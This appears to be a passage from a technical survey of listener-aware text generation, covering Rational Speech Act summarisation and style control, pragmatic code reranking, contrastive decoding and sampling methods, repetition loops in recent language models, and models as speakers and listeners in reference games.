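Darrin and colleagues tested the scores on reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference, using a separate network to match each summary to a review. The network chose the right review 76% of the time for summaries by Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, 66% for sentences chosen for uniqueness, and 46% for random sentences. The speaker score did worst of all. They suspect codebooking, as with the captions. In a test with eight graduate students, the figures were 93.75% for GLIMPSE and 85.18% for Llama, whose summaries were about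 17 times as long. That test had only 89 judgements across three methods, so the gap is probably two or three judgements. The more convincing result is that GLIMPSE's much shorter summaries were nearly as easy to match to their reviews.

But finding the right review is easier than summarising it. A sentence can be unique for many reasons, and Darrin and colleagues warn that a short, nonsensical one could get the highest uniqueness score. In their worked example, one of the "unique" sentences states what the paper is about, which the area chair already knows. A complaint that all three reviewers make would score near zero, although it may matter most to the decision. Darrin and colleagues therefore combine the three most common and the three most unique sentences in their summary. On an automatic measure of how well the main ideas are preserved, this summary scored 0.33 when built from generated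 text and 0.13 when built from copied sentences, against 0.23 for Llama. They still prefer the copied sentences, because an area chair can trace them to a reviewer.

### A listener that guesses the style

Wang and Demberg (2024), in *RSA-Control*, don't ask the listener to recover the content at all. Their listener guesses an attribute, such as whether a text is easy or formal, and the ordinary model takes care of the content. Each next word scores

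S0(word | article, summary so far) × L(attribute | summary so far, word)^λ

The listener is the same language model run with two competing prompts. For an easy summary, the target prompt is "Write a story for a primary-school student" and the distractor prompt asks for a research abstract for a professor. "Sick" is more likely than "bedridden" under the story prompt, so it raises the listener's probability for the easy style. The listener's prompts don't include the article. When Wang and Demberg added the article and the summarising instruction to them, the method controlled the style no better than direct prompting. Their explanation is that a reader usually doesn't know the article.

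They also let the weight change from word to word:

λ = λ0 + (r_c / r_a) × λ1

Here r_c is the share of the ordinary model's probability that the words favoured at weight λ0 keep, and r_a is the factor by which those words raise the listener's probability for the style. The extra weight is smaller when the basic weight is already effective or already distorts the content.

On 11,490 news articles, Llama 2's summaries scored 53.6 on a standard readability scale. Asking for a summary for a primary-school student raised this to 76.1, and adding the listener at weights of 10 to 20 raised it to 79.6, so most of the gain came from the prompt. ROUGE-L fell from 34.6 to 28.6 with the prompt and to 25.0 with the listener added. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles for informativeness out of 5 and gave the ordinary summaries 4.08, the prompted ones 3.60 and those with the listener 3.62. The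 summaries became easier to read partly because they left things out, and a listener that models only style does not penalize omissions.

The method did more for GPT-2, a model that doesn't follow instructions. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, it cut the average rate across six kinds of toxicity from 22.2% to 8.8%, while asking for polite language raised the rate to 25.1%. With a somewhat lower weight on the listener, human raters found the continuations as fluent as those generated without it but less coherent with the prompt (4.40 out of 5, against 4.73).

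### Programs for incomplete instructions

When a system generates code, the user is the one who leaves facts out. The user's instruction is an utterance, the program they want is its meaning, and the system has to infer that meaning, as the pragmatic listener does. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2024) explains an older form of this idea for text patterns. A user gives the example "01", which fits both "some 0s, then exactly one 1" and "some 0s, then any number of 1s". The system prefers the pattern with exactly one 1, because a user who wanted the other might have given a string with no 1s. This works when a computer can list all the possible programs and examples, which is impossible for ordinary code.

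Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, replace the full list with a small sample. A language model writes ten programs for an instruction I0, and then one new instruction for each program, describing what that program does. Every pair of programs, c_i and c_j, then competes:

margin = [log P(c_i | I0) − log P(c_i | I_j)] − [log P(c_j | I0) − log P(c_j | I_i)]

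If the margin is positive, c_i wins. Suppose the instruction is "Sort the list", and one of the programs also removes duplicates.

| Program | Log probability under the instruction | Under the other program's description |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts | −11 | −18 |
| Sorts and removes duplicates | −10 | −10 |

The program that removes duplicates is slightly more probable, perhaps because it is shorter. But the plain program scores higher by (−11 + 18) − (−10 + 10) = 7. A user who wanted the duplicates removed would probably have mentioned it.

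The final score puts a program's share of wins and its average log probability under all eleven instructions on a common scale, then adds them. Cao and colleagues compared this pairwise method with three other rerankers, using four open models and three sets of programming problems. It was the most accurate in 10 of the 12 combinations. One of the other rerankers uses the mutual-information score, which multiplies the program's probability by the probability of recovering the instruction from the program. The pairwise method was more accurate than this reranker in all 12 combinations, by 0.5 to 13.9 points. For Qwen2.5-7B on one problem set, its accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 52.0% for the mutual-information score and 49.5% for a random pick from the ten programs. In three of the 12 combinations, the advantage was not statistically significant in any of five repetitions.

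A direct version of the Rational Speech Act equations did worse than the pairwise contests wherever Cao and colleagues tried it. They attribute this to the generated instructions, many of which are paraphrases of one another. The direct version counts each paraphrase as a separate alternative, so a program can lose merely because it has several similar descriptions.

The pairwise method took 3.16 seconds per problem on one graphics processor, compared with 0.42 for the mutual-information reranker, and its running time grows with the square of the number of programs. It was the best choice only when the ten programs behaved differently from one another, and the simpler rerankers were more accurate when the programs mostly gave the same results on the tests.

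## Repetition in open-ended text and contrastive decoding

When a language model continues a story from its opening line, there is no input for a listener to recover, so the reference game has no target. The usual fault in such text is degeneration, where it becomes repetitive or incoherent. Contrastive decoding applies the idea of informativity here by subtracting a weaker language model's predictions from those of a stronger one.

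### What the most probable text looked like

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 continue the opening paragraphs of web pages for up to 200 tokens. One opening was about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, GPT-2 produced half a sentence about a study and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With pure sampling, it produced text about cattle that included the quotation "Lunch, marge."

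| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

A perplexity of 12.38 means that GPT-2 typically gave each token of human text a probability of about 8%, compared with about 68% for text from beam search. Human writing seldom stays highly probable for several words in a row. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that Grice's maxims explain this, since people avoid stating the obvious. They doubted that larger models trained on the same objective would fix the problem.

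Each time GPT-2 repeated a phrase, the probability of repeating it again went up. This held for the vast majority of phrases tested, including random ones.

They proposed nucleus (top-p) sampling as a remedy, which lets the number of candidate tokens vary with the context. Top-k sampling also removes the unlikely words that make pure sampling incoherent, but no single k suits every context, because hundreds of words could follow "She bought a" and only one is likely after "unic". Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later supplied a justification in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proving that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that each sampled token has nonzero probability in the true distribution.

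On a measure that combines human judgments with the model's probabilities, nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and pure sampling 0.67. Top-k sampling did nearly as well with a well-chosen k, scoring 0.94 at k = 640. Holtzman and colleagues mixed a tenth of the full distribution back in for this measure, because truncated distributions otherwise score close to 0. Nucleus sampling thus removed most of the loops without any model of a reader.

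### Subtracting a weaker model

Sampling can still drift, since one unlucky word may change the subject. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, went back to searching for the best-scoring text but changed the score. They run a strong model and a weak one from the same family, such as OPT-13B and OPT-125M, which have 13 billion and 125 million parameters. Each possible next word w scores

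log p_strong(w | text so far) − log p_weak(w | text so far)

Contrastive decoding is based on the idea that small models loop and ramble more than large ones. When both models favour a repeated word, the large one often gives it a lower probability, leaving some for better words.

Li and colleagues also introduced the cut-off against garbled text that guidance methods for large models later borrowed. A word qualifies only if

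p_strong(w) ≥ 0.1 × (probability of the strong model's top word)

Suppose the text so far is "Ada was born in Leeds. She was born in". The first two rows below are invented, and the third uses figures that Li and colleagues report for a nonsense token.

| Next word | Strong model | Weak model | Difference of logs | Passes the cut-off of 0.04? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leeds" | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.4 | Yes |
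| "1961" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.3 | Yes |
| "NetMessage" | 0.000000003 | 0.00000000000008 | 10.5 | No |

Greedy search would pick "Leeds" and start a loop. The subtraction puts "1961" ahead of "Leeds" because the weak model gives "Leeds" an even higher probability than the strong model does. "NetMessage" has by far the largest difference, for the same reason that garbled replies scored highest in the mutual-information chatbots, and only the cut-off removes it. When Li and colleagues dropped the cut-off, the MAUVE score, which measures similarity to human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

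The cut-off also keeps the method from rejecting easy words. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference is close to zero and many bad words would score higher. The cut-off leaves "orn" as the only candidate, because no other word has even a tenth of its probability.

That protection can also keep a loop going. If the strong model gives a looping word a probability above about 91%, all the other words together have less than a tenth of that, so none of them can pass. The subtraction then has only the looping word to score, and that word is chosen again.

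### In what sense the weak model is a listener

Li and colleagues interpret their method pragmatically, with the strong model as a knowledgeable speaker and the weak model as a less informed listener. A word to which the weak model already assigns high probability gives this listener little information, so the subtraction favours words that are relevant but not predictable.

The listeners in earlier sections infer from the words what the speaker has in mind. Here the listener is the weak model, and it only supplies the word's prior probability, which measures how surprising the word is. "NetMessage" is the most surprising word in the table, but a reader learns nothing from it.

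The score does correspond to a real listener if the objects are the two models. Suppose someone knows that either the strong or the weak model chose the next word, with equal odds. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was the strong one is

L(strong | w) = p_strong(w) / (p_strong(w) + p_weak(w))

This gives 40% for "Leeds", 91% for "1961" and over 99.99% for "NetMessage", the same order as the contrastive scores. The formula is the emitter-suppressor score from captioning at strength 1, with the weak model in place of the distractor. Text scores well if a strong model would write it and a weak one would not. This helps readers only where the models differ in something readers care about, such as getting facts right or staying on the subject.

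The experiments fit this second reading better. The text improved as the gap between the models grew, and the smallest model in the family worked best, whereas a stand-in for a reader should work best when it resembles readers. A model that looks only at the previous two words is weaker still, but it gave poor text, with a MAUVE score of 0.73. Li and colleagues explain that its mistakes are unlike those of the strong model. In summarisation, subtracting a small summariser gave lower ROUGE scores than ordinary beam search, because the most probable outputs of both models are good and the subtraction penalises them. The weak model seems to serve as a sample of the strong model's typical mistakes.

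One variant of contrastive decoding does contain a listener of the earlier kind. It uses the same network as both the strong and the weak model but doesn't give the weak copy the prompt, so the difference between their log-probabilities is the mutual-information score from the chatbots. Li and colleagues partly applied this idea by giving their weak model only the last token of the prompt. The restriction made little difference. People judged the text produced with it more coherent in 42.4% of comparisons, and the text produced without it more coherent in 40.4%.

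### Scores and readers disagree

Li and colleagues had language models continue 32-word prompts from news, Wikipedia and stories for 256 tokens. With GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia, people found contrastive decoding more coherent than nucleus sampling 71.4% of the time, and less coherent 20.2%. With the larger OPT-13B, the gap was smaller, at 55.6% to 24.2%, perhaps because a better model strays from the topic less when it samples. The gains in fluency were smaller, and on GPT-2 XL's stories people found nucleus sampling more fluent, by 49.0% to 40.4%.

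Contrastive search, despite its name, is a different method. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) introduced it, and it needs only one model. Among the few most probable next words, it picks the one with the highest value of

(1 − α) × p(w | text so far) − α × (highest similarity between w and any earlier token)

The method measures similarity between the network's vectors for each token in its context, so it penalises a word for resembling the text so far. It uses no listener or second model. The same paper lists as a limitation that the method always gives the same continuation for the same prompt.

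Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, compared the two methods with GPT-2 XL. Su is one of the inventors of contrastive search. These are their automatic scores on Wikipedia:

| Method | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 1.8 | 4.9 | −0.41 |
| Nucleus sampling | 92.2 | 86.5 | −3.03 |
| Contrastive decoding | 88.0 | 91.5 | −2.19 |
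| Contrastive search | 89.4 | 78.0 | −1.56 |

Diversity falls when a text repeats word sequences. Coherence is the average log probability that another language model assigns to the continuation given the prompt, so values nearer 0 are better.

Contrastive decoding scores highest on MAUVE, and contrastive search scores below even nucleus sampling. But when four native speakers compared pairs of texts for 150 prompts and chose which a person was more likely to have written, they preferred contrastive search to contrastive decoding by 68.5% to 29.5% on news, 65.0% to 33.0% on Wikipedia and 67.0% to 32.0% on stories.

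Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE does not reflect human preferences. MAUVE compares collections of texts, which a reader of a single text cannot do. The MAUVE scores also covered only the first 128 tokens, and some of contrastive decoding's worst failures come later. One sample about a Korean War river crossing started sensibly but ended by repeating the word "company" many times. The 91% limit could explain why contrastive decoding, which is meant to prevent such loops, produced this one.

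The coherence score is no more reliable, since greedy search scores best on it while producing text that is almost pure repetition. Su and Xu recommend judging the balance between coherence and diversity. They also say that contrastive search beats the sampling methods, but their graders compared it only with contrastive decoding. Their claim about sampling also relies on coherence judgments that Li and colleagues had collected.

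### A moderate and steady amount of information

All these search methods look for the text that maximizes some score. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Locally Typical Sampling* that good text does not have the maximum score. They give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but seeing it would be very surprising. People similarly avoid words that carry almost no information and words that carry too much, because they want to be efficient without being misunderstood.

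A word's information is its surprisal, −log p(w), and the entropy of the model's prediction is its expected surprisal. At each step, locally typical sampling ranks the words by how close their surprisal is to the entropy, keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold τ, and samples from those.

Suppose one word has a probability of 40% and sixty others have 1% each. The entropy is 3.13 nats, the most probable word's surprisal is 0.92 and each of the others' is 4.61. The rarer words' surprisal is closer to the entropy, so locally typical sampling with τ = 0.5 keeps fifty of them and drops the most probable word. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.5 would keep the most probable word and ten others. After "unic", the entropy and the surprisal of "orn" are both nearly zero, so both methods keep "orn".

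Meister and colleagues checked the theory on human text from three tasks. The gap between each word's surprisal and the entropy clustered around zero. Any model with accurate probabilities would show an average gap of zero, because entropy is the average surprisal, so how tightly the gaps cluster is better evidence for the theory.

The method reduced repetition. Human stories have a repetition score of 0.28, and its stories stayed close to that at most values of τ, while those from top-k and nucleus sampling exceeded it at many of their settings. At τ = 0.2, readers rated its stories only slightly higher than the rest, giving them 4.15 out of 5, compared with 4.12 for human stories and 4.09 to 4.13 for the other methods, with standard errors of 0.02. For summaries, beam search got the highest rating, 4.35, and the best setting of typical sampling got 4.32.

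Typical sampling did badly against contrastive decoding in tests by Li and colleagues. On Wikipedia with GPT-2 XL, people found contrastive decoding more coherent 88.7% of the time and typical sampling 6.7%. Those tests used τ = 0.95, which keeps nearly all the probability mass, so they are weak evidence about stricter settings. Still, a steady rate of information does not keep a text on its subject, since an irrelevant word can carry the right amount of information.

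### Loops in models of 2025 and 2026

Holtzman and colleagues' doubt about larger models was only partly justified. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found little looping in several models trained to follow instructions, but the problem returned in reasoning models. On problems from a US high-school maths contest, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers at low temperature, and a version with 32 billion looped in 37%. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops.

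*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, such as long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. One open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters looped on 62% of them. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, and neither looped on problems from the 2025 maths contest. Newer models have since replaced both. Every kind of model repeated digits, but repeated sentences occurred mostly in reasoning models.

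Ordinary requests can also trigger loops. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked the Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. The smallest model looped in seven of eight attempts to name the 88 constellations. In one attempt, the first 47 entries were mostly right and the next 41 were all "Volans". According to *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), verbatim loops are most visible in long chats, in small models that people run on their own machines, and in models with compressed weights.

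### Why loops start

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation for repetition, one based on repetitive training text and the other on copying circuits that form inside the network. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found that several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so the two explanations could both be correct.

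Pipis and colleagues describe another cause of repetition, which applies to reasoning models. They compared a student model, trained on another model's answers, with the teacher that wrote them. With greedy decoding, the student looped in 30% of its answers and the teacher in 4%. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more often than the teacher does, so the extra loops must come from errors in learning.

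Their explanation of those errors resembles the arithmetic behind "I don't know". Suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. A student that cannot tell which of five steps is right gives each of them 14%. Going back is easy to learn and keeps its 30%, so greedy decoding goes back every time. Pipis and colleagues trained a network from scratch on a path-finding puzzle with these numbers. With greedy decoding it reached the goal 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

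In a version of the puzzle where the teacher also explored wrong paths, sampling at a temperature of 1 broke the loops. The network still took 67.4 steps on average, whereas a perfect learner would have needed 24.6. The randomness ended the repetition but did not reduce the model's uncertainty about the correct path.

When a language model falls into a loop, it repeats meaning before it repeats wording. Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences of one looping answer by the model's internal representations, and the groups began to cycle while the wording was still changing. A remedy that checks only for copied text will therefore act after the loop has begun.

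### Why they last, and what stops them

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, show that top-p sampling, the 2019 cure, can itself trap a model in a repetition loop. Once the looping word has a probability of 0.9, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 leaves no other word to choose. They repeated sentences up to 200 times in eleven open models and checked whether each model could still choose a word that would break the loop. Under top-p sampling, 71% to 100% of the loops had no such word available, while under pure sampling every loop did.

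Sampling without truncation lets a model leave a loop, but this helps little if leaving is very unlikely. At a temperature of 0.6 without truncation, Qwen3-4B still looped to the length limit in 53 of 360 texts, compared with 59 under its recommended settings. If the chance of leaving is 0.1% per repetition, the model has only about a 10% chance of getting out within a hundred repetitions.

The standard response is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of words that have already appeared, including words the text needs to repeat. When Lazaridis and colleagues raised the penalty to 1.30 on one Gemma model, 22 of 30 attempts to write a Rust program ran to the length limit as their syntax got worse. A refusal became "I cannot help with thus" because the model had already used the usual wording.

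The DRY sampler, which *Don't Repeat Yourself* evaluates, penalises a word only if it would extend a passage copied from earlier in the text, and the penalty grows with the length of the copy. To protect formatting, it ignores copies that cross a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Chen and Wang found that it therefore misses loops in tables and database records, which are full of these marks and are where loops are most common. They added a penalty that grows with the number of times the passage has recurred. The table combines their results for five models on prompts for structured text. The accuracy figures come from maths tests on two of the models.

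| Sampler | Loops that ran to the length limit, out of 1,800 texts | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' settings | 319 | |
| DRY | 150 | 2.5 to 14.2 points lower |
| DRY and the count of recurrences | 0 | Same as DRY |
| Count of recurrences alone | 1 | Same as developers' settings |

The length penalty hurts performance on maths because derivations reuse their own expressions. Counting recurrences avoids this problem, but four of the five models then list fewer new items than they do with DRY. Both versions with DRY fail when a user wants repetition, with success at verbatim copying falling from over 90% to about 10%.

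Another option is to train the model not to loop. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes collecting loops from a model's output and finding the token where each one begins. Training then lowers the probability of that token and raises the probability of alternatives that were already plausible under the model. *DeLoop* (2026) similarly trains agents that repeat the same action to prefer the first later action that broke the loop.

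Lazaridis and colleagues tested the single-token method on Qwen3.5-4B with 400 prompts. Before training, 181 of them led to loops. Afterwards none did, and accuracy on other tasks did not drop much. Longer training brought back some loops and sharply lowered six of seven other scores. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports a similar side effect from preference training on whole answers. Faulty samples fell from 11.9% to 0.2%, but accuracy on school maths problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and an extra training stage raised it only to 92.7%.

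A text without a detectable loop may still make no progress. Of the 181 answers that had looped in the Qwen test, 113 still ran to the length limit after training. Lazaridis and colleagues also edited a few of the Gemma models' internal weights, which cut loops on new prompts and random seeds from 46 to 12 out of 384. When allowed to write longer answers, the larger models then corrected themselves endlessly instead. One kept returning to the title of one television episode and wrote "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly". It probably had not learned the title, which a repetition penalty cannot supply.

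## Large language models as speakers in reference games

A large language model may already produce descriptions that suit a listener, since it learned from text that people wrote for readers. If so, a separate listener model would add little. Reference games are a good test of this, because we can check whether a description leads someone to the right object.

### Probabilities that favour the full description

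Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, compared the probabilities that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, gives to descriptions with the scores of a Rational Speech Act speaker. Each of their 2,940 games had seven pieces of furniture that differed in type, colour, size and direction. The model read a list of the seven and had to identify one of them in as few words as possible. The theoretical speaker scored the same descriptions by

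S1(u | o) ∝ (L0(o | u) / |u|)^α

where |u| is the length of the description. Doubling the length therefore costs as much as halving the listener's probability.

Across all 386,510 scores, the two had no clear linear relationship. Within single games, the correlation averaged 0.30 and the rank correlation 0.74. The rank correlation was high mostly because the model ranked its own phrases apart from those Jian and Siddharth assembled from lists of features. Among the model's own phrases, it was only between −0.25 and 0.50. The model tended to favour a description with every feature over a shorter one that would have been enough.

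This evidence comes from one small model, and no human listeners took part. The standard of comparison is also debatable. Suppose the objects are a small red desk, a small yellow desk and a large red chair, and length is the number of words. "The red desk" scores 1/3 and "the small red desk" 1/4. But "the desk", which leaves the listener guessing between two desks, also scores 1/4. People often add a colour they don't need, so they would not match this standard either.

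The experiment is more informative about models as listeners. A literal listener depends on judging which descriptions are true of which objects. A simple rule that compared features made these judgments with 99.9% accuracy, and Llama made them with 97.3% accuracy. With seven objects to check, Llama would get all seven right for only 83% of descriptions if the errors are independent, so it would make errors more often in counting distractors than in judging single objects.

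### Longer and still ambiguous

Photographs are a harder test. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, marked one object in each of 1,485 photographs and asked models to describe it so that someone else could find it. Half the prompts added a request to be as brief as possible. People then saw the photograph without the mark and either clicked on the object they thought was meant or reported that several objects, or none, fitted the description. When a description worked, they also marked the words that had helped.

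| Descriptions | People found the object | Words that did not help | Machine listener found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 89.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o, asked to be brief | 51.7% | 52.8% | 40.1% |
| LLaVA-34B | 46.5% | 92.9% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA-34B, asked to be brief | 36.8% | 56.1% | 35.2% |
| People, speaking | 92.2% | 9.2% | 64.6% |
| People, writing | 89.3% | 7.3% | 63.7% |

GPT-4o did best of the models tested, but four in ten of its descriptions failed, and nine in ten of the words in its successful ones did not help. It is a 2024 model, so newer ones may well do better. Most of its failures came from photographs with several objects of the same kind, where it succeeded 48.1% of the time, compared with 83.3% when there was only one. Human speakers succeeded 91.7% and 93.5% of the time, respectively. In a photograph of a parade, a person wrote "the fire truck farthest from the camera",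 while one model mentioned the truck's ladder, what firefighters use such trucks for, and the spectators.

These descriptions are long and contain plenty of specific, true detail, but they often omit the one detail that separates the object from its neighbours. People often use the object's position for this. Asking GPT-4o to be brief removed some useful words along with the padding, and the share of cases in which people saw several possible matches rose from 24.0% to 31.5%.

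Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, found that a description can be shorter without being less informative. They measured a description's specificity by having CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, use it to rank 5,000 photographs. With GPT-4o-mini's ordinary descriptions, CLIP ranked the right photograph 7.9 on average. Telling the model to be as concise as possible improved the rank by about two places. Limiting it to 200 characters gave a rank about ten places worse than the concise instruction did, so how the model was asked to be brief mattered as much as the length.

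The two results are compatible because most of the 5,000 photographs have nothing in common with the target. Naming the subject and a few details is enough to distinguish the target from those photographs, but not to distinguish one fire truck from another.

Kapur and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini pad human captions without adding information. "There are three girls playing a video game together" became a sentence that began "In the current situation, there are a total of three girls". Both versions are true of the same pictures, so an ideal listener would treat them alike. CLIP did worse with the padded versions, giving the right photograph an average rank of 34.2, compared with 26.8 for the originals. This may be because it had seen the originals in training. Thirty human judges also preferred captions with extra information to padded captions of the same length.

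The results for the machine listener in the table, CogVLM-Grounding, are less reassuring. This model draws a box around whatever a text describes. On spoken human descriptions, it agreed with people 65.0% of the time about whether the description worked, while two independent listeners with the same success rates would agree about 62% of the time. It also did slightly better with LLaVA-34B's brief descriptions than with its long ones, whereas people did ten points worse with the brief ones. Using this listener to choose between the two prompts would therefore have favored the one that worked worse for people.

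### Adding the listener explicitly

Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Same Wavelength?*, tested explicit inference in a party game. The speaker sees a number on a scale from 0 to 100 between two opposites and gives a short clue, from which the listener guesses the number. For 75 on a scale from "hot" to "cold", a clue might be "early winter". The game has no list of alternatives, so a language model writes 32 clues and the system picks one at random with probability proportional to

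S0(clue | number) × L(number | clue)

This is the pragmatic speaker from earlier sections with an informativity weight of 1. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was both the base speaker and the listener. The table gives the average distance between the guess and the right number, so lower is better.

| Clues from | Qwen's guesses | Llama's guesses | People's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, asked directly | 14.39 | 15.18 | 15.48 |
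| The same, with the listener | 7.66 | 9.87 | 11.92 |
| Qwen, reasoning first | 12.25 | 12.74 | 14.23 |
| The same, with the listener | 6.79 | 8.62 | 11.61 |
| People | 9.85 | 8.54 | 8.98 |

The listener helped in every comparison, including those where people did the guessing, so the model had not already done all the useful reasoning about its audience. Its written reasoning often weighed a few alternative clues, but weighing all 32 with explicit probabilities worked better. When the target was 60 on a scale from "short" to "long", the direct clue, "jeans", led people to guess 84 on average, while the listener's choice, "novella", led them to guess 49.

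The machine judges exaggerated the gain. People's guesses improved by about half as much as Qwen's. The best machine clues also looked clearly better than human ones when Qwen guessed, but people did clearly better with the human clues. Llama, which had no part in writing or choosing the clues, fell between the two. A model that scores its own clues can probably give high scores to clues based on associations that people don't share, which is the same risk of language drift that affected captions.

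Qiu and colleagues gave every clue the same cost. This was harmless in a game that allows only a few words, but it means the result provides no evidence about speakers that can write a paragraph.

Explicit inference did not significantly improve the models' accuracy as listeners. Without it, large models already guessed nearly as well as people. Their probabilities were clustered around a few numbers, which left Bayes' rule little to adjust, whereas people's guesses were more spread out. An overconfident listener is a particular problem for a generator, which uses the listener's probability and not only its best guess.

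Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced the probabilities with rules. In their system, described earlier, GPT-3.5 proposes and judges descriptions, and a rule either picks one that excludes every distractor or sends the best ones back for more detail. The objects were written descriptions of scenes, such as a small red ball in front of a blue wall, and each distractor differed from the target in at most two features. For 100 games in each setting, one of the researchers checked by hand what share of the distractors the final description excluded.

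They compared the system with a single prompt that asked GPT-3.5 for a distinguishing description and included a worked example. With one distractor, the two did about equally well. With four or eight, the full system excluded a larger share of the distractors than the prompt did. An ablated version that stopped after one round and took the best of ten descriptions did worse than the prompt at every number of distractors.

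So the gain came from the repeated rounds. Selection alone wasn't enough, probably because the component that writes the descriptions sees only the target, while the single prompt also showed GPT-3.5 the distractors.

The system's weak point was its judging. With four distractors, the first round often produced a description that a person could see was sufficient, but GPT-3.5 did not judge it sufficient, so the system kept adding detail. Some descriptions from late rounds became literary or repeated the same feature. A listener that underrates a good description therefore makes the speaker wordier, even when the speaker is supposed to stop as soon as the description works.

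The same paper gives a case where explicit inference helped a model as a listener. "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests an unusual killing, because a speaker would normally describe an ordinary one with the simpler "killed". When asked directly which event the speaker meant, GPT-3.5 almost always chose the ordinary one. In the version with separate steps, GPT-3.5 proposed other wordings for each event, judged whether any was simpler than the speaker's, and judged which event was more likely. A rule then picked the most likely event that had no simpler wording, which was the unusual one about 80% of the time. However, accuracy on the plain sentence "Black Bart killed the sheriff" fell from almost perfect to about 80%. The test used only 15 stories and an old model.

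### When one model both writes and judges

Using a language model as the listener assumes that it can recognise a good text. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested whether models that judge text well also write it well. They gave 14 models the same items in two roles. As speakers, models had to reject a false assumption in a question, choose between words such as "a" and "the", or complete a logical conclusion. As listeners, they had to judge whether a finished answer was appropriate. None of these tasks is a reference game, and the false-assumption task covered only three models.

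Many models were better at judging than at writing. On one set of questions with false assumptions, Mistral-7B wrote an acceptable answer 2% of the time but judged answers correctly more than 30% of the time. On the word-choice task, Qwen3-14B was 56 percentage points more accurate at judging than at choosing. By contrast, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word on that task but were 14 and 18 points less accurate when judging other sentences.

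This gap helps when the writer is weak, because reranking needs a listener that recognises the better candidate even if the speaker rarely produces it first. When the writer is strong, the listener may reject sentences that were fine.

Success in one role did not reliably predict success in the other on the same item, either. GPT-4o chose the right word in 64% of the items it had judged correctly and all of those it had judged wrongly. Some of the gaps may reflect formatting, because several models ignored the instructions for formatting their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave a usable judgment on only 5% of the logic items. One would have to test a listener that fails this way on each new task and prompt before relying on its scores.

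Models show a different weakness in reference games with abstract shapes. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on conversations in which people had repeatedly described the same 12 tangrams, figures made from a few geometric pieces, to one another. Over several rounds, each group had settled on its own short names for the shapes. The models had to work out which shape a message meant.

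Without the earlier conversation, the models did little better than the 8.3% expected from guessing, while people new to the game did well from the start. Given the same group's earlier messages and the right answers, the models reached about 80%, but only 30% to 50% with messages from other groups. The comparison favours the models, since the human newcomers learned only whether they were right.

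A listener with access to the conversation can approve a phrase that would mean nothing to an outsider, while a listener without it can reject one that the reader would understand at once. The models were also less accurate on different messages than people were. When Tan and colleagues presented messages in their original order, each model's accuracy across messages correlated with people's at between 0.10 and 0.27, compared with 0.42 between two halves of the human group.

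*Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution Tasks?* (Junker, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that models have trouble even with colour patches when the meaning of a colour word depends on the other patches. Much of what a contrastive description must convey depends on context in the same way.

### Charging for words

If current models say too much, the usual score may not stop them. Earlier sections described the base speaker's log probability as the cost term because it falls with every token. But chat models have learned to write long answers, so they give stopping early a low probability. Suppose a model has written "The object is a red fire truck" and gives a probability of 0.1% to ending there. If it writes twenty more tokens, each with a probability of 80%, and then certainly stops, that continuation has a probability of 0.8^20,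 or about 1.2%. The longer description is about 12 times as likely. If the extra detail also slightly raises the listener's probability, both terms of the score favour the longer description.

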